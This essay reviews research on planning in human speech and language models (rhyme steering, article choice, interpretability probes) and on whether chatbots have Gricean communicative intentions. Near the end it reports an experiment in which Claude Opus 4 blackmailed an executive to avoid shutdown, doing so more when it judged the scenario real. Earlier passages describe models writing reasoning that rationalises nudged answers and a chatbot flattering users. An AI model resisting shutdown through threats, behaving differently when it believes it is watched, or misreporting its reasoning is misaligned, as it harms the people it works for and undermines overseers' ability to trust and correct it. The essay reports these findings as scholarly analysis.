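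Other experiments give shorter and longer estimates. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) cite studies in which people describing several objects had planned only one or two of them before they started speaking. *Planning intonation under cognitive constraints of speaking* (2024) cites evidence that German speakers could prepare the whole of "Die Maus frisst den Käse" ("The mouse is eating the cheese"), including its sounds, before speaking. According to *Scope of Message Planning* (2025), people plan less far ahead when they are short of time or have other things to keep in mind. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* (2021) suggests that there might be no fixed unit of planning.

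In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 35 skilled typists as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The researchers trained simple decoders to read the context, word, syllable and letter from the recordings, and information about each rose in that order. The decoders could detect a word from about 1.5 seconds before the typist began it, its first syllable from about half a second before, and its first letter from about a fifth of a second before. They could read up to five successive letters at once. The brain seems to keep these letters separate by changing the pattern for each one as its turn approaches and passes, so neighbouring letters have different patterns at any given moment.

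Grammar also affects when the names in a sentence become active in the brain. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) recorded activity from the surface of the brain in ten neurosurgical patients as they described cartoon scenes. In active sentences like "Dracula is hitting Frankenstein", the pattern for each name appeared as the patient said it. In passive ones like "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", the patterns for both names stayed active throughout, mainly in two regions at the front of the brain, one favouring the subject and the other the object.

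### When a later word counts as a plan

Researchers can also train decoders, called probes, on a language model's internal activity. Several studies have found that probes can predict words a model has not yet produced, and some researchers take this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such predictions are not enough to show planning. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the model would need no plan, since each number follows from the one before. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

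Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a network has read n tokens. It is planning for some later token or concept t if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the network to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t is not simply the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the network to produce words before t that make t fit.

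A model might meet only the first condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model did not choose that word to lead up to "Austin".

By this standard the typing study is also only suggestive, because nobody altered the typists' brain activity to see whether they would type different words. The arithmetic experiments come closer to a causal test, because Ferreira and Swets varied how hard the last digit was to work out and found that this changed when people said the first word.

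### From "accountant" back to "an"

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" can test for backward planning because it depends on the sound of the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" for the right reason, a model needs some information about a word it has not yet written.

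They looked for that information with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's internal blocks from a long list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Each entry in the list is a feature, and ideally it responds to a single recognisable thing, such as a word or a topic. Researchers can then trace which features raise or lower which others. In the version of Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters (14B), they found roughly this sequence at the word "is":

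1. The words about financial records activate features for accounting.
2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its opening letters, "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. "An" becomes the most probable next token, and the model writes it.

Hanna and Ameisen traced features in five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. All five usually got "a" right, which is easy because "a" is far more common than "an". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of those cases right.

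The small models sometimes computed the coming word but failed to use it when choosing the word before it. In another task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which calls for "is 1". Models below 14B could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Results were less clear in a Spanish version, where the coming noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la". The features there represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

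Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features mattered by changing them. Setting the planning features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly made it less likely to write "an". Multiplying the same features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong made the correct "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not. Neither intervention made much difference where the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can write the usual article without a plan. Boosting the planning features also worked on the 4B and 8B models. These models had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but use it unreliably.

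The features for "accountant" promote "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote the article, not directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. Deleting the planning features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is hard to believe of "is 1 dog", where the 14B model also succeeded.

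The evidence here is good, but only for a plan that extends one word ahead. Rhyme lets researchers look for plans that extend further.

### The rabbit

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

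The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which had activated the two candidate words. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing words that made sense and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

They then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words leading up to it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. When the researchers traced the source of the original "like", they found that the "rabbit" features had helped produce it by activating features associated with comparisons.

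The team could also add features for a word unrelated to the poem. One couplet began with the silver moon casting its gentle light, and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With features for "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With features for "rabbit" added, it wrote about the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit. The planned word overrode the rhyme with "light" in both lines, but each line is grammatical and leads naturally to its last word. The team tested both words on 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line on the planned word in 70% of cases.

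Changing a representation of the last word changed the sentence that led up to it, which is striking evidence for both forward and backward planning. It doesn't show how often the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the tools may have missed the plan. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as success cases. Claude is a closed model, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on it and used open models instead.

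### Rhyme in other models

An early test found no planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well enough with "grab it". But features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to produce that word. The researchers' best guess is that cues from the sound of "grab it" combined at that point with cues from the idea of compulsion in "had to".

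The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the code contains a "1" for the second position. A feature promoting that "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and sometimes on the next token of the same task, the model improvised.

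Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme. It seemed to begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for the end of a line of poetry became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which provided the sound to match.

To test for a plan, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. When the researchers cut the last word off both the original and altered lines and had the model finish them with the features still altered, it produced the new rhyme about as often from either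 line. They concluded that the models planned forward but showed no strong sign of planning backward.

The researchers did find hints of shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features midway through simple prose stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to suit the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

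Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report much more planning. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with a simpler method. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they recorded its activity at the end of many lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the averages, and added it to the model's activity at a single token. This changed Gemma2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as reliably as the normal one did.

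Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by hiding the first line, removing the last word of the second, and having the model fill it in. If the second line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should tend to find the rhyming word even without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, and models recovered the new rhyme from lines written under the altered rhyme about as well as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines. The researchers also repeated the "a" and "an" test with questions whose answers were nouns. In all 23 models, moving the model towards a different noun changed the article it wrote beforehand. They call this kind of planning universal, though weaker in small models.

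In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, up to 70 billion parameters, to find where the information about the rhyme sits. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better from the activity at the line break than from the activity at the words just after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the other rhyme. It did so 63% of the time at the most effective layer, though with only five pairs of prompts, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, but they did when Ma and Rui changed the activity at the last word of the first line. In these two models, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break even though the models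 didn't use it from there, which is the situation Hanna and Ameisen had warned about.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the models explain part of the disagreement. Gemma-2-2B is very small, and Hanna and Ameisen, like Maar and colleagues, find that planning grows with size. Architecture or training must also matter, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but does not carry its rhyme at the line break.

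But the Qwen-3 family appears in three of these studies, and they describe it differently. The tests must therefore matter too.

| Study | Models | What the test for planning required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing a planned word alters the ending and the words before it | Planning in about half the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a specific later word alters the next word, a word in between and the ending | No planning |
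| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | The altered line makes the new rhyme easier to reach | Forward planning, little backward |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | The second line suggests the rhyme with the first line hidden | Planning in all models |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | Changing the activity at the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |

The studies differ partly in what the model has to plan. Claude had candidate words ready, whereas most work on open models concerns rhyming sounds. A model that stores only the sound "-ight" at the end of the first line could pass Maar and colleagues' test, but it would fail Nainani and colleagues' test, which requires a feature for the specific word.

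Another issue is where researchers make the change. Maar and colleagues treat a successful switch at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. But a model that looked back at "wing" only when it needed a rhyme would also switch if its representation of "wing" were changed to something that rhymed with "light". Changing the representation there can't distinguish planning from looking back, so the case for planning depends on the words between "wing" and the rhyme.

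The two tests of those words have opposite weaknesses. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two lines, and a strong push could hide any help from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the push, which makes their test more sensitive, but their method averages over many lines with the same rhyme. Lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" may share a subject as well as a sound, so some of the effect could come from the model writing about light rather than planning a particular ending. Their results with "a" and "an" avoid this problem and agree with Hanna and Ameisen's, except on how small a model can be and still plan.

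It seems safe to say that language models sometimes plan, that larger ones do it more, and that the ability develops piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because a model has to learn separately how to prepare for each kind of ending, and does so only where it improves predictions enough. Pretraining does little to encourage planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", that counts as one error, but the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. In reward training the model has to continue from its own words, so a badly chosen article or opening can spoil the rest of the answer, which may create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues did find stronger planning in models after instruction training than in the corresponding base models, and Nainani and colleagues found that such training improved planning that the base model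 already did.

The models in these studies are small by current standards, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. If planning continues to increase with model size, current models plan more than these results show.

### Plans written out in words

The unhurried students in the arithmetic experiment could wait two seconds and think. A language model ordinarily can't pause like this, because it runs through a fixed series of layers for each token and then has to produce one. Maar and colleagues quote an argument that a system that takes constant time for each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Written reasoning gets around this limit, because each token written before the answer gives the model another run through its layers.

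Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the internal activity. An assistant that writes "first define the terms, then give the two objections" before starting an essay has an explicit plan. An explicit plan can cover many pages, much more text than a plan for a rhyme, and people can read it without special tools.

The plan a model writes out is not always the one it follows, and can itself be the product of an implicit plan. Maar and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote out reasoning to justify them. To do this, a model must already favour the answer before it writes the first step. As with the line about the rabbit, the model settles on the end first and then writes text that leads to it. A reader made the same comparison in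 a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, about a case in which Claude settled on a number and then produced a calculation that led to it.

Models are also increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found that it internally identified Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

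### From a planned word to a message

Levelt's speaker starts with a thought and then finds words for it. In the couplet, this order was reversed. The rhyme word came first, and the model then generated content that led to it. When the researchers put in "green", the model wrote about a meadow, though nothing before that had suggested it would. Human poets also work backwards from a rhyme. The "accountant" case is closer to ordinary speech, because the content of the answer comes first and determines the small words around it.

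Even so, a speaker plans a message for a listener, as Levelt's applicant did when choosing what to say to two academics. The experiments on models involve no such listener. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming would do so even if nobody were going to read the sentence.

Much of the evidence from people has the same gap. The typists were reproducing sentences that someone else had chosen, and the students were announcing sums to an experimenter who already had the answers. Both groups planned what they produced, but they had hardly anything to tell anyone. A person or a network can therefore plan a word without having a message for someone. To find a message in a model, researchers would have to show that what it prepares to write depends on its representation of what the reader knows or believes.

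## Communicative intention

A person can cause someone to believe something without telling them anything. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) tried to explain what telling adds. He tested a series of simple definitions against difficult cases, and much of the dispute over whether language models mean anything by their words is about whether they could satisfy his final definition.

### From the handkerchief to a definition

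Grice first proposed that people mean something by an act if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience. He then imagined someone leaving B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective would suspect B. This person intends the detective to form a belief but doesn't tell the detective anything. The trick depends on the detective not realising that anyone left the handkerchief there on purpose.

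So Grice added that the person must want the audience to recognise the intention. This excludes the handkerchief, but it still includes other cases that aren't telling. Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. Herod and the child openly let someone know something, but they do it by showing the evidence.

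Grice illustrated communicative intention by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose a man wants Mr X to believe that somebody has been too familiar with Mrs X. If he shows Mr X a photograph of the two together, Mr X will be suspicious whatever he thinks the man intends, just as if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene works only if Mr X thinks the man is trying to inform him, and not just doodling. The man means something by the drawing because he relies on Mr X to recognise his intention.

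The same object can be used with or without communicative intention. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard changes the handkerchief story so that Ludo and the detective are together at the scene, and the detective asks who the murderer might be. Ludo looks the detective in the eye, takes out what they both know is Merel's handkerchief, and theatrically throws it on the ground, thereby telling the detective that it was Merel.

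The definition covers more than beliefs. To get rid of a greedy visitor, a host could throw a banknote out of the window or point to the door. Only the pointing means anything, since only the pointing relies on the visitor to see what the host wants. On Grice's account, then, a person means something by an act under these conditions:

- The person intends the act to have some effect on an audience.
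- The person intends the audience to recognise this intention.
- The person intends the recognition to help bring the effect about.

Grice refined his account of meaning in two ways. First, recognising the speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely trigger a reaction. If someone blushed automatically whenever they recognised the purpose of a certain grunt, the grunt still wouldn't mean anything. Second, only the immediate intended effect counts towards what a person means. If, to make her brother hurry, a woman tells him that the shops close at five, she means only that the shops close at five.

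### What the definition asks of a chatbot

Stone and Stojnić use the example of a user who asks Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Each part of the definition sets a condition that whatever produced that sentence must meet.

| Part of the definition | What the answer would require | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An intended effect | Something in the system aims at the user's believing that Madrid is the capital, and not only at a likely or well-rated sentence | The system represents what the user believes, and changing that representation changes what it writes |
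| Recognition | The system represents the user as taking the sentence for an attempt to tell them something | If the user seems to take it for a grammar example, the system makes clear that it was an answer |
| An effect through recognition | The system counts on the user to believe the sentence because it is telling them so | With a user who distrusts it, the system offers something more like the photograph, such as a map |
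| A reason and not a trigger | The system treats the user as able to doubt the answer | It meets doubts with grounds, and not with whatever wording makes people give in |

A system with none of these states could still write the sentence about Madrid, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether a model has them. Researchers would have to vary the listener and check whether the model's words change appropriately, or find the states inside the network. Even appropriate changes could have a simpler cause. For example, a model might offer a sceptical listener a map only because links tend to follow sceptical questions in its training text.

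### Goals, commitment and feedback

Stone and Stojnić think it is hard to argue that today's chatbots meet this standard. They cite the goals that training gives a chatbot, the way it chooses its words, and how little it responds to whether it has been understood.

The objection about goals is that reward training scores texts, not messages. Stone and Stojnić imagine a chatbot whose reward favours agreeable words. A user asks which of two claims, P or Q, is right, and adds that they think it's P. The chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It says "yes" because the word sounds pleasant, and in the second answer the word doesn't make sense.

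The reward, then, need not favour any particular message, but the trained system may still have one. Levelt's college applicant presumably wanted a place at the college, but he still meant that he didn't know the play well enough. Under Grice's rule about immediate effects, getting the place is not part of what he meant. A chatbot's answer could likewise result from reward and still aim to make the user believe something about Madrid, provided that such an aim exists somewhere in the computation.

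The objection about choice draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. An intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what to do. *Rational Planning Agency* describes how someone with a partial plan must work out the means to carry it out, and how earlier plans limit the means they consider. For example, Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he doesn't consider it because he has also planned to meet an old friend. Such plans help creatures with limited time and capacity for thought, but someone who has stopped deliberating may miss a better option.

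A speaker who has decided to tell a friend that her essay is dull will look for a kind way to say so. That decision rules out "It's stunning", which would please the friend more but doesn't say that the essay is dull. A system that only looked for the highest-scoring reply would keep "It's stunning" as a candidate until it chose a reply. Stone and Stojnić describe chatbots as choosing in roughly this way, and they doubt that such a choice involves a commitment to any specific outcome.

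A system can in principle both maximise a score and have commitments. Roy has shown how to add plans and intentions to the standard mathematics of rational choice, and has modelled how they simplify decisions for an agent with limited resources. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an AI architecture with fairly direct representations of beliefs, desires and intentions, whereas language models have no such components built in.

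Stone and Stojnić's description also fits training better than it fits the trained network, which ordinarily writes token by token without comparing the scores of finished replies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready at the start of a line, the word worked rather like one of Bratman's plans. It posed the problem of how to reach that word, and it favoured wording that led there. A written plan does this more plainly, since an assistant that has written "then give two objections" now has to find two objections.

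Stone and Stojnić anticipate the point about written reasoning and reply that the extra steps may make the output more coherent, but that the same reward model still guides the choice, now with constraints. This seems to dismiss the point too quickly, because a constraint that an agent sets for itself and then works within is most of what Bratman meant by a plan. The better reply is that these constraints commit the language model to a stretch of text, while a communicative intention has to be a commitment to changing what someone thinks.

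A reward model tracks what raters as a group preferred, not what the current user believes or has understood. Stone and Stojnić add that it is unclear what it would mean for a reward to favour effects produced by someone recognising an intention.

But writers often get no feedback from individual readers either. Someone who writes a geography textbook for thousands of strangers never learns whether a given pupil understood it, but certainly intends to tell them that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The writer does, however, have a pupil in mind, and some idea of what that pupil knows and how they will react to a sentence. Whether a language model has anything similar is a separate question.

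### The argument from causes

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen takes no stand on whether language models have intentions of any kind. He argues that they cannot have intentions *about* mental states, which Grice's definition requires. The argument, published in 2026, runs as follows:

1. A system that learns only from statistics about what goes with what cannot learn what causes what.
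2. Language models learn only from such statistics, so they do not understand causes.
3. Theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, consists in grasping a causal theory.
4. Language models therefore have no theory of mind, and no concept of a belief or an intention.
5. To assert, ask or promise something, a speaker must intend to affect an audience's mind through its recognition of that intention.
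6. Language models therefore cannot perform speech acts.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. The chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because a long dry spell in Murcia makes rain more likely to follow and also leads people to pray.

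Some invented numbers show why the records alone can't settle the matter. Suppose there is a drought half the time, and the church prays in every drought and at no other time. The daily chance of rain is 17.1% after a drought and 10% otherwise. An observer would then find:

P(rain | prayer) = 0.171

P(rain | no prayer) = 0.10

Now suppose someone makes the church pray at random times, which Pearl writes as do(prayer). The droughts come as they did before, so the prayers make no difference:

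P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.171 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.136

That is the overall chance of rain. If prayer did bring rain, the old records could be identical, but do(prayer) would raise the chance to 17.1%. Someone who has only the records needs a further assumption about causes to choose between the two explanations.

For the third step, Tiehen gives a miniature theory of mind in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Only a newcomer who already understood "causes" could learn from this that "pain" and "anxiety" refer to the states between the damage and the nail-biting.

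The conclusion is limited, because Tiehen grants that a model can utter "It is raining" and that the words mean that it is raining. He imagines a chatbot that handles prayer requests for a church in Murcia and writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever people mention a drought. The words and the occasion are right, but in his view the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might hear the request and act on it.

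### How the premises fare

Pearl's point about learning applies to someone who can only observe, but language models learn from text in which people report what they learned by intervening. The economists' paper about Murcia states which causal explanation they favour, and a model's training text can include that statement. Tiehen reports Pearl's view that an AI system could use causal models that people have made. Tiehen could reply that a text-trained model learns only how the word "causes" is used with other words.

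That reply is harder to maintain for models that also act. Developers now train models on tasks in which the model writes a program, runs it, sees the result and is rewarded for success. Running a changed program is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and its result is the kind of evidence that the church records lack. When Claude repaired The Argument's crashed video game, it had to find the cause of the crash and change it. The second step of the argument may have described the models of 2022 fairly well, but it doesn't describe current training.

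Bonard identifies a more general weakness in arguments of this type, which is that they infer what a system lacks after training from what it lacked before. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that people need some knowledge, such as the difference between objects and processes, before they can learn a language, and that networks like ChatGPT's start without any. Bonard replies that even if people need this knowledge beforehand, a network might acquire it along with the language.

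The evidence on theory of mind is mixed. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. GPT-4 passed a version in which someone moves a photo within a shared Dropbox folder. Tiehen also describes a study by Street and colleagues (2024) that asked about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe. On questions with six levels of nesting, GPT-4 answered 93% correctly and people 82%. But Ullman found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 did much worse when such stories were changed slightly, and Stone and Stojnić cite work from 2023 to 2025 that casts doubt on how well chatbots track beliefs in natural and ongoing conversations.

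Tiehen doesn't dispute the high scores, but he suggests that models get them in a different way. A child who sees Joanna crying has to infer that she is in pain, because nobody can see pain. When a model is given the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is in its input just as the word "crying" is. The model could learn which mental words go with which others and use that to answer the questions, with no theory of hidden causes.

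This is partly a claim about what happens inside the network, which researchers have begun to study. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues examined how Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, follows stories in which two characters change the state of objects and may not see each other's actions. The network gave each character, object and state a kind of internal tag, and answered questions about a character's belief by looking up the matching tags. If the story said that one character could see the other, another tag added what that character saw to the lookup. When the researchers altered the tags, the answers changed. The tags form a record of who knows what, which is more orderly than a set of associations between words for mental states. But the stories were very simple, and the network used the record to answer questions about characters, not to decide what to tell someone.

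Another 2025 experiment, by Moore and colleagues, came closer to real communication. A player had to persuade someone to change their choice by revealing the right information, and first had to find out what that person knew and wanted. People did 11% better at this than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the players were given the other person's preferences, o1-preview did better than people. The researchers guessed that people have an implicit causal model of others, which leads them to ask questions. This fits Tiehen's view well, although o1-preview is now an old model.

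Tiehen argues that theory of mind is so useful that a system that had it would use it all the time, to plead, bargain, threaten and lie for its own ends. He finds little sign of this. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail and ruin him, it did not follow up and seemed to want nothing. Tiehen says regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would impress him far more than test scores.

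In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment very close to what he asks for. Models managing a fictional company's email learned from it that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did so too. A threat fits Grice's definition, since it works only if the victim recognises it as a threat. Claude also seems to have been doing more than continuing a thriller. In a version where it first considered whether the situation was real, it made the threat in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested.

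Anthropic designed the situation to leave the model few other options, so the result shows what a model can do rather than what it usually does. Tiehen's test is also biased, because developers train assistants to be honest and not to threaten people, and a considerate person with an excellent theory of mind doesn't blackmail anyone either. A fairer test would look at harmless uses, such as whether a model explains the same thing differently to a child and to an expert, and whether it does so because of what it represents each of them as knowing.

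Tiehen acknowledges that the fifth step can also be challenged on different grounds. On some theories, asserting something means expressing a belief, and a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of one. He also mentions the suggestion that chatbots might make proto-assertions, which resemble assertions but require less of the speaker. Three-year-olds usually fail the test about Sally's marble but still regularly tell people things, which suggests that some such category is needed regardless of chatbots.

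### Whether people fit the definition

The example of three-year-olds suggests a broader reply, that the Gricean picture isn't true of people either. Those who deny that models have communicative intentions tend to assume that competent speakers form the layered intentions Grice described. If psychology has shown that they don't, and we compare the two architectures fairly, we may find no good reason to credit people with communicative intentions and deny them to models. *Do Language Models Communicate?* makes a related argument, that the requirements for communication in the "stochastic parrots" paper, a well-known 2021 critique of language models, exclude much of what we count as communication.

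This reply weakens the case against models but does little to support the case for them. If hardly anyone has Gricean intentions, a language model's lack of them no longer counts against it. But then we also can't use those intentions to explain how Ludo's telling the detective differs from secretly planting a handkerchief. People and courts draw that distinction easily, so we would need another explanation of it, and we would have to ask again whether models meet its conditions.

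Grice anticipated this worry and denied that he was filling our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought that speakers rarely formulate an intention explicitly, and that we work out what they intend much as we work out the intentions behind other actions. We assume that people mean what their words usually convey, and if we are still in doubt, we consider what they are trying to do. For example, if a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, we infer that he doesn't want a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterwards. Grice remarked that when a philosopher has to explain an obscure passage in his own work, his answer is more like a decision about how to take what he said than a memory.

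Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, finds it unclear how to apply words like "intention" to chatbots, and cites this disclaimer in fairness to Grice. Taken at face value, it makes communicative intentions ordinary and leaves human ones intact. Grice's tests are whether an utterance conveys what such a sentence normally conveys and whether it suits the obvious purpose of the exchange. They help us decide *which* intention someone has, once we know that they have intentions. Claude's answer about Madrid passes both tests, but so would a parrot that happened to squawk "pump" at a fire. Passing them therefore doesn't show that a speaker has intentions.

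Levelt's speaker begins with a message. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and asked where that message comes from. Real Sciences' *Dilemma of speech production* summarises his complaint that researchers admire the art of speech but say nothing about the artist. Dennett's alternative has no inner author. Many small processes, which he called demons, put forward words and phrases at the same time, and these compete until the ones that best suit the person's present concerns win. In a pure version of this account, what the speaker wants to say is not settled until the competition ends, and people discover what they meant partly by hearing themselves say it.

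If that is how people talk, producing words with no prior message hardly distinguishes language models from them. But much of what we call intending to say something would then be an explanation given afterwards. Piwek quotes a similar claim by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that the reasons people give for their actions are mostly rationalisations after the fact. A slip of the tongue and a lie can consist of the same false sentence, and we tell them apart by what the speaker was trying to say. Dennett would have to distinguish them some other way, perhaps by what the speaker does next.

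The evidence on speech also counts against the view that competition among words alone determines what people say. Levelt's speaker who said "a v-, a horizontal line" dropped the wrong word after one sound, so something other than the words must already have made it wrong. The students who announced sums usually had the answer before they began to speak. Dennett's account is more plausible for small talk, in which people often seem to find out what they think by talking.

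### States that do the work of an intention

Other philosophers still require intentions but are less concerned with what they are made of. Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does, so a network could have an intention if one of its states did the job that intentions do in people. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if people produced the text that language models do, we would take them to be acting on beliefs and desires, and asks whether the same is true of the models. Piwek finds it too convenient to dismiss chatbots for supposedly lacking intentions, since they may have "functionally equivalent states". Training arguably gives them implicit goals about following instructions, and prompts may add other goals. Green and Michel, whom Tiehen discusses, would require only that a speaker have an objective, partly because some kinds of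 intention may need consciousness.

Functionalism leaves human intentions as they are, which is an advantage over Dennett's demons. Its cost is that someone has to say what the job is. If having an objective means only that a system's behaviour tends towards some result, a thermostat has one. For a communicative intention, the ideas of Bratman and Grice together suggest a fuller description. The state would have to do these things:

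- It settles what to get across before the words are complete.
- It persists while the system looks for words, and rules out wording that doesn't serve it.
- It represents a change in what the listener believes or does.
- It leads to different words when the system's picture of the listener changes.

Experiments so far address these points separately. The work on rhymes and on "an accountant" concerns the first two, for single words. The tags in Llama may be part of the other two, for characters in a story. To show that all four work together, an experiment would have to study one system talking to one listener.

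Some philosophers look for communicative intention in behaviour rather than in a system's internal workings. Bonard proposes listing the mental abilities that suffice for human communication, finding the experiments psychologists use to detect them, and adapting those experiments for AI. This wouldn't require understanding the system's internals, just as people knew they could communicate with one another long before they knew anything about brains. *Going Dennettian about Gricean communication* responds to the charge that Grice asks too much of speakers by using Dennett's intentional stance, the theory that a system has a belief or an intention if attributing it reliably predicts what the system will do. Gricean intentions would then be a pattern in people's behaviour and would not require a matching series of inner events.

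Applying the stance to chatbots means comparing how well different descriptions predict their replies. "It wants me to know the truth about my essay" predicts one set of replies, and "it writes what raters tend to like" predicts another. The second description predicted better when ChatGPT praised Amanda Guinzburg's essay without having retrieved it. The first may predict better when an assistant responds to a user's misreading by explaining its answer another way. Because this approach goes case by case, it doesn't settle whether chatbots in general have communicative intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suspects that part of the difficulty is that philosophers built their theories around human speakers, and these theories often fit chatbots badly.

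### Cicero

One program did have something that its designers called an intent. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once. Nothing enforces the deals they make, so a player has to persuade the others and guess whom to trust. Cicero went about writing a message in roughly this order:

1. It predicted what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far.
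2. A planning algorithm chose a move for Cicero, and a move that it would like the recipient to make.
3. A language model wrote possible messages to fit those two moves.
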